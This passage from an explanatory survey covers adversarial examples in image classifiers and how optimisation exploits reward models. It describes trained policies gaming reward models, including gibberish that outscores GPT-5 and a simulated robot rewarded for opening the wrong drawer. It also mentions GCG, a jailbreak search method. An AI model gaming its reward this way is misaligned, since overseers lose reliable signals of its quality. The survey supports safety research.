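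On the inner sphere, the squared coordinates of any point sum to 1. A random point spreads this total over all 500 coordinates, so the network's result is close to the average coefficient, which was acceptable. Suppose one coefficient is 1.2. A search can move the point until the matching coordinate holds the whole total, and the network's result is then 1.2, which is wrong. Random tests mainly constrain the average, and many sets of coefficients have an acceptable average. Even when Gilmer and colleagues started with all the coefficients correct, further training lowered the average loss but raised the worst-case loss, and errors reappeared within 1,000 steps. With an unlimited supply of new training points, however, the same network learned every coefficient correctly.

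Image classifiers have a similar gap between random and directed changes. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, start with a linear classifier that labels a picture correctly. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and suppose that the classifier then makes an error with probability μ. The errors fill a half-space, which is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the picture has. It exceeds the distance d to the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting this probability equal to μ gives Ford and colleagues' formula:

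d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise vector has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of pixel values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is 38.8, about 167 times the distance to the nearest error. Ford and colleagues' example uses small pictures with 3,072 values, where the typical length is 5.54 and the nearest error is still 0.23 away.

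Reducing the noise does not help a random test find that error. With noise of typical length 0.23, the chance of crossing the boundary is below one in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰, because almost all of the noise points in irrelevant directions. Gradient search instead moves straight towards the boundary. The same classifier has a 1% error rate averaged over random directions and a boundary 0.23 away in the worst direction.

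Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with the nearest errors that gradient search could find. For most test pictures the two were close. The search can miss the nearest error, so its result is only an upper limit on the true distance. For one picture of a panda, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy versions with σ = 0.08 as "miniature poodle". The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. A region with a flat boundary at that distance would contain 38% of the noisy pictures.

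Training can also break the half-space assumption. Of the networks that Ford and colleagues compared with the formula, the one trained on pictures altered to fool it deviated most, and its errors were further away than predicted. On handwritten digits, a network trained this way resisted small directed changes better than an ordinary network but was less accurate in random noise (78% against 97% at σ = 0.3).

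In principle the formula can fail completely for the original picture. Suppose a classifier is wrong only on the 1% of noisy pictures that lie furthest from the original. With the same noise of σ = 0.1 and 150,528 values, the original's nearest error is about 39 away, while the formula gives 0.23. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, however, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error, whatever shape the errors form. In this example the median noisy picture is about 0.16 from an error, which is within the limit of 0.23.

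### Unfamiliar inputs need not be mostly wrong

The flaws found by strong search tend to be off-distribution, but that does not mean a learned objective is wrong about most off-distribution inputs. A photograph covered in random noise is off-distribution for a classifier trained on clean photographs. In the worked example, the classifier still labels 99% of such pictures correctly, even though a picture it gets wrong lies at a distance of 0.23 from the original.

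The argument about strong search needs only the first claim, and even a weaker version of that claim is enough. The errors on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres are points that the training distribution could have produced, and the mislabelled Sudokus were in the training set. Both kinds of error escaped notice because they were rare. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, explain why off-distribution flaws should still be common. Data often lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, so there are many directions in which to leave that surface. Even a classifier that is right everywhere on the surface can be wrong close to it.

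Even if the second claim were true, it would not establish the danger. If a reward model scored every unfamiliar response too low, the low scores would steer an optimiser away from those responses, and the only harm would be missing some good ones. Conversely, a reward model could be right about almost every unfamiliar response and still have rare flaws like those in the earlier best-of-n example. Checking a reward model on random strings of tokens therefore tests only the second claim, not the first.

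## What does gradient search find in an image classifier?

The effects of strong search are easier to see in image classifiers than in chatbots, because anyone can look at the resulting picture and judge whether it shows a dog. Most of the classifiers in these experiments learned from ImageNet, which contains 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The network computes a raw score for each category. A final step, the softmax, exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Researchers call a category's probability the network's confidence in it.

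Gradient search changes a picture step by step to raise the score of a chosen category. When the search has to stay close to a photograph, it tests whether changes too small for people to notice can alter the score. It can also start from noise, without that limit, and look for whatever picture scores highest.

### Small changes to a photograph

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label. Their program minimised the size of the change plus a penalty for missing that label, and adjusted the balance between the two to find the smallest change that worked. On AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, the average change over 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary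 digital image, yet AlexNet labelled the altered pictures "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues named such pictures adversarial examples.

The paper also compares directed changes with random ones on the same networks. One small network read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset, with a test error of 1.64%. Directed changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misread every digit. Random noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of digits, so testing with noise alone would have made the network seem robust.

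A much cruder search also finds errors. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a single step, moving every pixel up or down by the same amount according to the sign of its gradient. On MNIST, steps of 0.25 left the digits readable to people, but one network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Networks of this kind misread about 1% of ordinary test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the errors to the network's almost linear response to small changes, which allows thousands of tiny changes in the right directions to add up. They compare such a classifier to a Potemkin village because it works on natural data but fails elsewhere.

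### Confident labels for pictures of nothing

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a digit classifier 10,000 images of pure random noise. For 98.35% of them, its confidence in some digit was above one half. Unlike in the earlier example with noisy photographs, the classifier was wrong on most of these unfamiliar inputs, so finding an error required no search.

Finding noise that a classifier would mislabel as a chosen category was harder. None of the noise pictures was labelled an 8. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories, a classifier mislabelled most of 1,000 noise pictures, but never as a truck or an airplane. After one gradient step towards the truck category, the classifier labelled noise as a truck every time. One step towards the airplane category succeeded 24.7% of the time.

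Gradient search found errors that remained after a classifier was trained on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier until it made no errors on such noise, but a single gradient step from the noise still produced confident mistakes.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used several methods to search for "fooling images", pictures that people cannot recognise but that an ImageNet classifier labels with high confidence. Two of the searches were evolutionary, changing pictures at random and keeping a new one whenever the classifier gave it higher confidence in some category than any earlier picture. One changed individual pixels, and the other changed a small program that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. Nguyen and colleagues also ran gradient ascent, starting from the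 average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and stopping when confidence reached 99.99%.

| Search | Confidence in the target category | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution of single pixels, 20,000 generations | 21.59% (median) | Static |
| Evolution of patterns, 5,000 generations | 88.11% (median) | Regular patterns with some features of the category |
| Gradient ascent | 99.99% (stopping point) | Mostly unrecognisable, with blurry traces of the category |

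The search that changes single pixels can in principle produce any picture, including every picture the other searches returned. Yet it reached much lower confidence than the pattern search, even with four times as many generations. The pattern search can produce fewer pictures but came closer to the highest learned score, so being able to produce a wider range of pictures did not make a search stronger.

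The regular patterns often contained something that distinguishes the category. The "starfish" picture had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that because a classifier learns only to separate its categories, the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the region that photographs of baseballs occupy. The softmax adds to the problem because the probabilities must sum to one even when the picture shows none of the categories. Goodfellow and colleagues instead attribute the patterns to the search procedure. Their fooling images were noise with a gradient step added, so a picture can fool a network without regular patterns.

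Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the ImageNet network with 9,000 of the pattern images in an extra category for fooling images. The network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had made with the same drawing method into the extra category. It had learned to detect the style of images from that search, so the drop in confidence doesn't show that it would resist a different search. On MNIST, 15 rounds of such retraining made no difference.

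### How restraint makes the pictures readable

Researchers also use gradient search to find out what a network has learned, a technique called feature visualisation. They choose a category or an internal unit of the network and search for a picture that activates it strongly. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that plain gradient ascent doesn't work well for this, because it produces noise and fine, meaningless patterns to which the network responds strongly. After a long search, some of what the unit normally detects also appears, but the patterns dominate. The network's design seems to be part of the cause, since layers that skip pixels or pool them together leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

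Recognisable pictures appear when researchers restrain the search, which they can do in several ways:

- A penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses fine patterns, along with some genuine edges.
- Shifting, rotating or rescaling the picture slightly before each step favours pictures that score well under all these changes.
- A generator trained on photographs can supply the candidates, so that the search covers only pictures the generator can draw.

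The first two methods change what the search maximises, and the generator limits which images it can reach. Olah and colleagues place these methods on a spectrum between unrestrained search, which gives adversarial examples, and searching a dataset for the photographs that score highest. Dataset search is best-of-n with real photographs as the base distribution, and its results look sensible. Szegedy and colleagues found that the held-out photographs that most activated a unit in AlexNet shared clear visual themes, although the same network labelled slightly altered photographs as ostriches.

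The restraint is therefore partly responsible for making the picture readable. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that a learned generator gives the most photorealistic results, but that it may be unclear what came from the generator and what from the network. Restraint also lowers the learned score. Nguyen and colleagues found that penalising extreme pixel values made their gradient-ascent pictures more recognisable but slightly reduced the network's confidence.

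Olah and colleagues describe one method that changes the search without changing the objective or the set of possible pictures. A picture can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradients of colour to fine texture, and the search can adjust the strengths of the waves instead of the pixels. They rescale the waves so that fine texture no longer dominates each step. The peaks in the score stay where they were, but the search climbs in a different direction and may end on a different peak.

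### Classifiers trained against the search

The restraints so far act on the search. Adversarial training changes the network instead. Ordinary training lowers the average loss on labelled pictures, while adversarial training lowers the average of the worst loss near each picture:

minimise over the weights: average over (x, y) of [ max over changes δ of size at most ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

At each step, a short gradient search finds a damaging change δ to each training picture x, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The label y stays the same because a change smaller than ε should not alter what the picture shows.

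In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues ran gradient ascent on the category scores of classifiers trained this way. They used no penalty for roughness and no learned generator, yet the pictures showed recognisable animals and objects. Their ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, while the version of AlexNet that Nguyen and colleagues fooled was 57.4% accurate. Anyone who chose between these two networks by their accuracy on test photographs would therefore have picked the worse one for gradient search.

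Santurkar and colleagues still limited their search. Each run began from a random picture with the average colours and layout of photographs in the target category, and ended after 60 steps. The search could move the picture a distance of at most 40 from its start, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. The typical distance between two ImageNet pictures is about 130, according to the forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Some of the realism may come from the starting pictures.

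The results also contained errors that people could not see, since a picture of a recognisable dog can still have a learned score that is too high. Santurkar and colleagues' pictures scored 259 on the Inception Score, which uses another classifier to rate generated pictures, while BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, scored 233. But on a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better, their pictures scored 36.0 and BigGAN's scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too, including the one behind the Inception Score.

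Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made a more controlled comparison in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They trained two networks of the same design, one normally and one adversarially. On both, they ran the same unregularised gradient search, starting from noise and from photographs, to maximise individual units in the layer just before the category scores. On the ordinary network, the search easily reached high values, but the resulting pictures looked meaningless or hardly different from the starting ones. On the robust network, it produced recognisable features, and a given unit produced the same kind of feature from different starting pictures. The test photographs that most strongly activated the unit also showed that feature.

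In another experiment, Engstrom and colleagues altered one picture until the network's internal description of it matched that of a second picture. With the ordinary network, the altered picture still looked like the first one. With the robust network, it came to resemble the second, even when the second belonged to a category missing from the training data. When they kept the search close to the first picture, it could match the description in the ordinary network but not in the robust one. Adversarial training had used small changes to pictures, but it also affected the results of much larger changes.

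### What belongs to the model and what to the search

Nguyen and colleagues got different kinds of picture from the same network by changing the search, and Engstrom and colleagues did so by changing the network while using the same search. The picture therefore depends on both the model and the optimiser. Noise doesn't show that a network has learned nothing about dogs, since the same network may sort photographs of dogs well, and a readable dog may owe its appearance to a generator.

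This is good evidence for the weak form of the claim, which is that the optimiser affects which errors matter, but it doesn't establish the strong form. The classifier's weights alone determine each picture's score, and the optimiser determines only which of the many high-scoring pictures the search finds.

The robust network's advantage also appears under a search very different from the one Engstrom and colleagues used. A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise in many small steps, and a classifier's gradient can steer each step towards a category. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) compares pictures made from the same random seed and category label, and reports better ones with a robust classifier than with an ordinary one. This helps answer a defender of the strong form, who could object that Engstrom and colleagues had to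 choose an optimiser to compare the two networks. Two searches are too few to show that robust classifiers do better under every optimiser, but they suggest that part of the difference comes from the networks.

### Predictive features that people cannot see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many of the patterns gradient search finds, treated so far as mistakes, are real evidence. On this account, photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the category well but that people cannot interpret and small changes can destroy. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalise it for using them. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) sets out the definitions. A feature is useful if it correlates strongly with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an adversary has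 changed each picture by up to ε in the most damaging way. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

In their main experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network entirely on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong. For example, they altered a photograph of a bird so that another network classified it as a bicycle, then added it to the training set with the label "bicycle". In one version they chose the target labels at random, so what people could see in a picture did not predict its label. The newly trained network still classified ordinary photographs well. It should have failed if the alterations were meaningless quirks of the other network, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of bicycles.

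Different networks share errors, which fits this account because networks trained on the same images would be expected to pick up the same predictive patterns. Szegedy and colleagues found that changes made to fool one digit network caused another with smaller layers to misclassify 20.3% of digits, while larger random noise caused no errors. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the predictions of twelve networks trained from different seeds. Changes aimed at just one of them, with the larger step of 0.25, still made the average wrong on 87.9% of digits.

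Some of these patterns may be more recognisable to people than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that changes computed for the same picture using many different networks look like noise individually, but averaging them can reveal recognisable shapes, such as a frog.

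Other adversarial examples seem to be plain mistakes. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructs some that reflect faults in one classifier rather than any property of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are less useful than ordinary image features, because a network cannot learn equally good general-purpose representations from them alone. The evidence therefore supports a mixture of features and bugs. Similarly, the reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained from different seeds shared some errors but not others.

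Both are "model error" if the term means only the gap between learned and true scores. In both cases, people see a bird, so the true "bicycle" score is low while the learned one is high. But the term can mislead as a diagnosis, because it suggests that training failed. Ilyas and colleagues argue that training found patterns that do predict the labels. The patterns become misleading when an optimiser adds them to a picture without adding the bicycle that normally goes with them.

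Bugs and non-robust features need different remedies. More photographs of the same kind would not remove a non-robust feature, because it would predict the labels in the new photographs too. Retraining from another seed might remove a particular bug but could introduce others. To stop a network from relying on features that people cannot see, engineers have to change the training objective, as adversarial training does.

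### How far adversarial training has gone

Adversarial training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment, it cut the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect. Later methods use stronger searches during training. However, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* notes that other kinds of attack can still fool the resulting networks, so any robustness figure depends on the attack used to measure it.

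The post also describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which the network's errors were hard to separate from changes in what people see. They altered photographs by a distance of up to 30 to change the labels that robust classifiers gave, then showed the results to people for up to 0.8 seconds. People's answers changed too, while random changes of the same size had no effect. If the true score is what people see at a glance, it changed along with the learned score.

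In 2018 two AI alignment researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether training could remove the flaws that a powerful search finds in a neural network. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep such flaws however much computing power went into training them. Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work given a large enough network and enough data. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes Gaziv and colleagues' result as a sign in Christiano's favour, but says it may be too early to decide. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the weakness affects most convolutional networks, which have long been standard in image recognition.

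Even successful adversarial training covers only the changes that engineers thought to include. Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier to tell horses from zebras, but it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and gradient search on it did not turn zebras into convincing horses. The method also requires changes known to preserve the correct answer. Small changes in pixel values are a reasonable choice for pictures, but adding the word "not" to a chatbot's answer can reverse its meaning, so engineers cannot assume that similarly worded answers deserve the same reward.

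## What does strong search find in a reward model?

Gradient search works on pictures because a program can make any pixel slightly brighter and get a slightly different score. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no token lies one per cent of the way from "love" to "hope". Researchers have several ways around this, and the high-scoring texts they have found range from ordinary English words to long stretches of gibberish.

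### Searching without small steps

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A program can compute the gradient, which shows how to change those numbers to raise the score, but the changed numbers usually match no token in the vocabulary. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which researchers first built to find text that makes chatbots ignore their safety training, therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens. It then tries them out, keeps one that raises the score, and repeats.

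Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response from the reward model, not a gradient. It takes gradients only through the policy's probabilities, which can change smoothly even though tokens are discrete.

Errors are also harder to recognise in a search of text, because even a small change of wording can change the true score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* that a single odd response is not enough to show an error, since engineers test reward models on pairs. The researcher has to produce two responses and show that the worse one scores higher, so somebody has to judge which is worse.

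### Any sequence of tokens

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, dropped the requirement that responses be readable. They trained a policy with GRPO and no KL penalty. Before the reward model scored a response, a fixed rule replaced the policy's tokens with other tokens, so a fluent answer reached the reward model as gibberish.

The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Each of the 100 test prompts had eight responses, and every response was compared with GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

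| Responses | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Swapped tokens, before training | −18.15 | 1.1% |
| Swapped tokens, after training | +43.78 | 100% |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The trained policy's response mixed punctuation and scraps of several languages with repeated strings such as "BrowserAnimationModule", and the reward model gave it 43.75. GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On average, the policy's gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers by 26 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap that large implies that a person would choose GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion comparisons.

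Only search found gibberish that this reward model scores highly. The random tokens are the most informative control, because they show that the model does not score gibberish highly in general. Even the best of the eight random responses to each prompt averaged −2.33, almost 20 points below GPT-5. Swapping tokens doesn't explain the high scores either, because the swapping rule never changed and the swapped text scored worse than random tokens until training began.

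This reward model scored nearly all of the random noise correctly but made enormous errors on other inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, by contrast, gave high-confidence predictions for most random noise.

Zhang and colleagues used only the reward model's scores, so keeping its weights and gradients secret would not have stopped the search. Olah and colleagues traced some of the meaningless patterns in their pictures to the way gradients pass backwards through a network's layers. That cannot explain the gibberish here, because no gradient passed through the reward model.

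A second swapping rule gave similar results, with an average score of +33.64 and 97.6% of responses beating GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues also cut these responses short to see where the score came from. Shortened responses of up to 1,792 tokens scored lower on average than GPT-5's answers. Adding the last 256 tokens raised the average from about +7 to above +30. Training had scored only complete responses, so it had not pushed up the scores of shortened ones. The ending may also carry extra weight because the score usually comes from the last token.

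The finding also holds for a reward model from another model family, built from Qwen3-8B. On this model, GPT-5's answers averaged +8.12 and random tokens averaged −7.94. After training, the two swapping rules reached +14.81 and +16.86, and more than 90% of the responses from each rule scored higher than GPT-5's.

### Every one-token answer

Nobody knows whether a score of 43 is close to the highest this reward model can give, since no one can try every sequence of 2,048 tokens. But trying every one-token answer is easy. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) took ten reward models, with vocabularies of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, and scored every token as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This search has no optimiser error because it always finds the highest-scoring one-token answer.

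The highest-scoring words make sense. A reward model with 2 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2, ranked "LOVE" first. A 3-billion-parameter model from the same developer, built on Llama 3.2, ranked "freedom" first. The models differed more in what they ranked lowest, which was slurs and words for violence for the Gemma model and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama model. Both also ranked ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom, although the question had nothing to do with those groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data.

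To compare the scores with human judgements, they used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. They slightly reworded the question and had each reward model score more than 7,000 of the site's entries. The models' rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the visitors' and 0.55 with one another's. Visitors ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. "Black people" came about 200th among visitors and about 6,600th among the models.

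Some of the disagreement between models and people isn't error, because visitors to such a site are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures and answered a different question. But the models agreed with one another more than with people, which would fit the shared errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models trained from different seeds. Their top entries still varied, with five models ranking "Unconditional love" first, one "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*.

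Christian and colleagues then ran GCG on the Gemma model to look for longer answers. For the original question, "LOVE" had scored 4.56. The search surrounded it with asterisks, which chatbots use to mark bold type, and the score rose to 9.05. When they dropped the one-word limit and asked for the best thing ever, one top-scoring string of about 20 tokens contained "authentic Love" and ended with "Cheers friend!" When they asked for the worst thing ever, a high-scoring string contained "This famous response WINS!" The lowest-scoring strings were mostly code.

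These strings are ungrammatical, but most of them are recognisably about the question. GCG could have put any token in any position, as could the policy in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but its strings were much closer to language than the policy's. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. Christian and colleagues searched a smaller reward model for much shorter strings, with limited computing power, and GCG may have missed stranger strings that score higher.

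### Text that a chatbot would write

Bukharin and colleagues looked for errors without leaving the kind of text that a language model writes. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy that starts from an ordinary chatbot, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and uses two reward models. One is the target, R̂₁, and the other, R̂₂, acts as a check. If the target scores a response above the starting chatbot's average for that prompt, the policy receives

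R̂₁(x, y) − λR̂₂(x, y)

where Bukharin and colleagues chose λ from 8, 10 and 12. Other responses receive a lower reward. The search therefore looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates as terrible. It does not look for the target's highest score.

An attack counted as successful if the target gave one of two responses a higher score and a judge preferred the other. The table gives the success rates with human judges, who compared 50 pairs for each method. "Ordinary optimisation" means training a policy on the target's score alone, for three times the duration that gave the best results.

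| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary optimisation | Replacing words with synonyms | Bad responses that scored well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | 20% | Repetition of the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | 13% | Long text with gibberish in the middle |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | 18% | Text without punctuation |

Ordinary optimisation found far fewer errors. In a separate test with a gold model, Bukharin and colleagues found that responses from ordinary optimisation were often still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Zhang and colleagues also trained on the target's score alone, but all the resulting responses were gibberish. The reward models and settings differ, but a likely reason is that a policy starting from fluent text produces fluent responses first, and can raise its score for a long time by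 making them a little more elaborate.

Human judges confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter target, while Llama 405B, a large language model, confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues warn that responses that fool the reward model may also fool a model judge. Experiments that use another model for the true score may therefore undercount the errors that search finds.

Attacks on one Nemotron reward model did not work on the other. This is only weak evidence that each model has its own flaws, because the method partly guarantees the result by rewarding responses that the second model scores badly. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can therefore miss errors that the models share.

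They also tested how well disagreement between two reward models predicts a bad response. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold model's score among ordinary responses (−0.05), but a strong negative one among responses from the adversarial policy (−0.70). Disagreement is thus a useful warning only when it is extreme, which may help explain why penalising it throughout training has had limited success.

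Adding about 1,000 of these bad responses to the training data, each paired with a better one, made a reward model harder to exploit. After two rounds, the same search no longer succeeded, although a different search might have. Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the original. Yet the model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%.

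All these searches target bad responses that score too highly. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, also searched for good responses that score too low. Their method builds a response one token at a time. From the most likely next tokens, it chooses the one that most misleads the reward model, with an extra term that keeps the text fluent. Random changes and attribute-based prompting, in which a language model varies a chosen quality of the text, also found overrated bad responses but largely failed to find underrated good ones. An optimiser misses such good responses, as it would miss the valid Sudoku grids that Pang and colleagues' reward model rejected.

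### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

A robot's policy can produce only movements that the robot can make. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera frames and an instruction to estimate the probability that the robot has succeeded. The simulator recorded what happened, but Robometer never saw that record.

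| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| RoboReward-8B, a second learned reward | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Before training, the robot succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer, the upper one, in 14.1%. Training on either learned reward made both outcomes more common. Training on the simulator's record clearly increased only success, so the learned rewards were at fault, not the task or the training algorithm. The effect carried over to a physical robot, where the wrong-drawer rate was 8.3% before training, 24.2% after training on Robometer and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

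The robot looks normal when it fails. It reaches out, grips a handle and pulls open the wrong drawer. The search didn't have to find an unusual input to cause this, since the untrained policy already opened the wrong drawer about one time in seven and optimisation made that mistake more frequent.

Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by exp(R̂/β). When the penalty weight β is large, exp(R̂/β) is close to 1 + R̂/β. The probability of an outcome is then multiplied by about

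(1 + average score for that outcome/β) / (1 + average score overall/β)

This exceeds 1 whenever the outcome scores above the overall average. Robometer gave successes 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, because most attempts achieved little and scored close to zero. Wrong-drawer attempts therefore gained from scoring above the overall average, even though successes scored slightly higher. Under strong optimisation, the very highest scores matter more. In a more restricted version of the experiment, where the policy could choose only among 24 fixed sources of randomness, one algorithm settled on the highest-scoring options, and the success rate fell as wrong-drawer attempts replaced successes.

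Robometer's overall accuracy gave no warning of this. The chance that a random success outscores a random failure was 0.850, which looks respectable. Against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, barely better than a coin toss. The overall figure is a weighted average, and wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of failures:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The other 83% were mostly fumbles that any reasonable reward model would score low, and they hid the weakness that optimisation later exploited.

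Luo and colleagues tested their explanation on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The untrained policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy competed with stacking the target. They compared Robometer's average scores for the two and predicted, before training, that decoy stacking would increase in one of three arrangements. Decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule was right in all nine studies, although they made two of the predictions after training.

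The explanation also suggested a repair. After each attempt, the program returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, redrew the camera frames and scored the new frames with Robometer. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then got no credit for it. With this reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by about as much as they did under the simulator's record. Decoy stacking fell to zero in the arrangement where it had reached 69%. Redrawing the frames without moving anything back did not help, so the cause was the credit for moving the wrong object. The repair needs a simulator during training, because nobody can reset a real kitchen this way after every attempt.

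### Gradients through an image generator

Reward models for pictures allow true gradient search. Pixels vary continuously, so a program can calculate how the score depends on each pixel, and from that how to adjust the image generator's weights to raise the score. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, did this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which draws pictures from written prompts. One of the reward models they used rates a picture's beauty from 1 to 10, and their method raised its scores more than 200 times faster than a reinforcement-learning method did.

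The pictures improved at first, but later the generator produced almost the same high-scoring picture again and again. Clark and colleagues took this as a sign of deficiencies in the reward. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) disputes that reading, with a proof that the collapse follows from maximising expected reward, however good the reward model is. If a perfectly accurate reward model gives one picture the highest score, a generator that maximises the average score will draw that picture every time. People may want variety, but a score that rates one picture at a time cannot measure it, so collapse alone is weak evidence of error in the reward model.

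Comparing two reward models gives a better indication of how much of a gain is error. Clark and colleagues trained generators on Human Preference Score v2 and on PickScore, two models that predict which pictures people prefer, and scored the results with Human Preference Score v2. Training on Human Preference Score v2 itself raised the average score from 0.270 to 0.354, while training on PickScore raised it only to 0.287, about a fifth of the gain. The other four-fifths need not all be error, since the two models may have learned different tastes that people really hold. With CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches its prompt, the score kept rising while the pictures got visibly worse.

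Clark and colleagues also ran a test that links these generators to the fooling images made from pixels. They trained the generator to draw a mouse that an ImageNet classifier would label "cat". It drew animals with the shape of a mouse and the texture of a cat, which made the classifier's reliance on texture visible. Szegedy and colleagues had changed such labels by altering pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Both searches used exact gradients, but Clark and colleagues' search could change the picture only through the generator.

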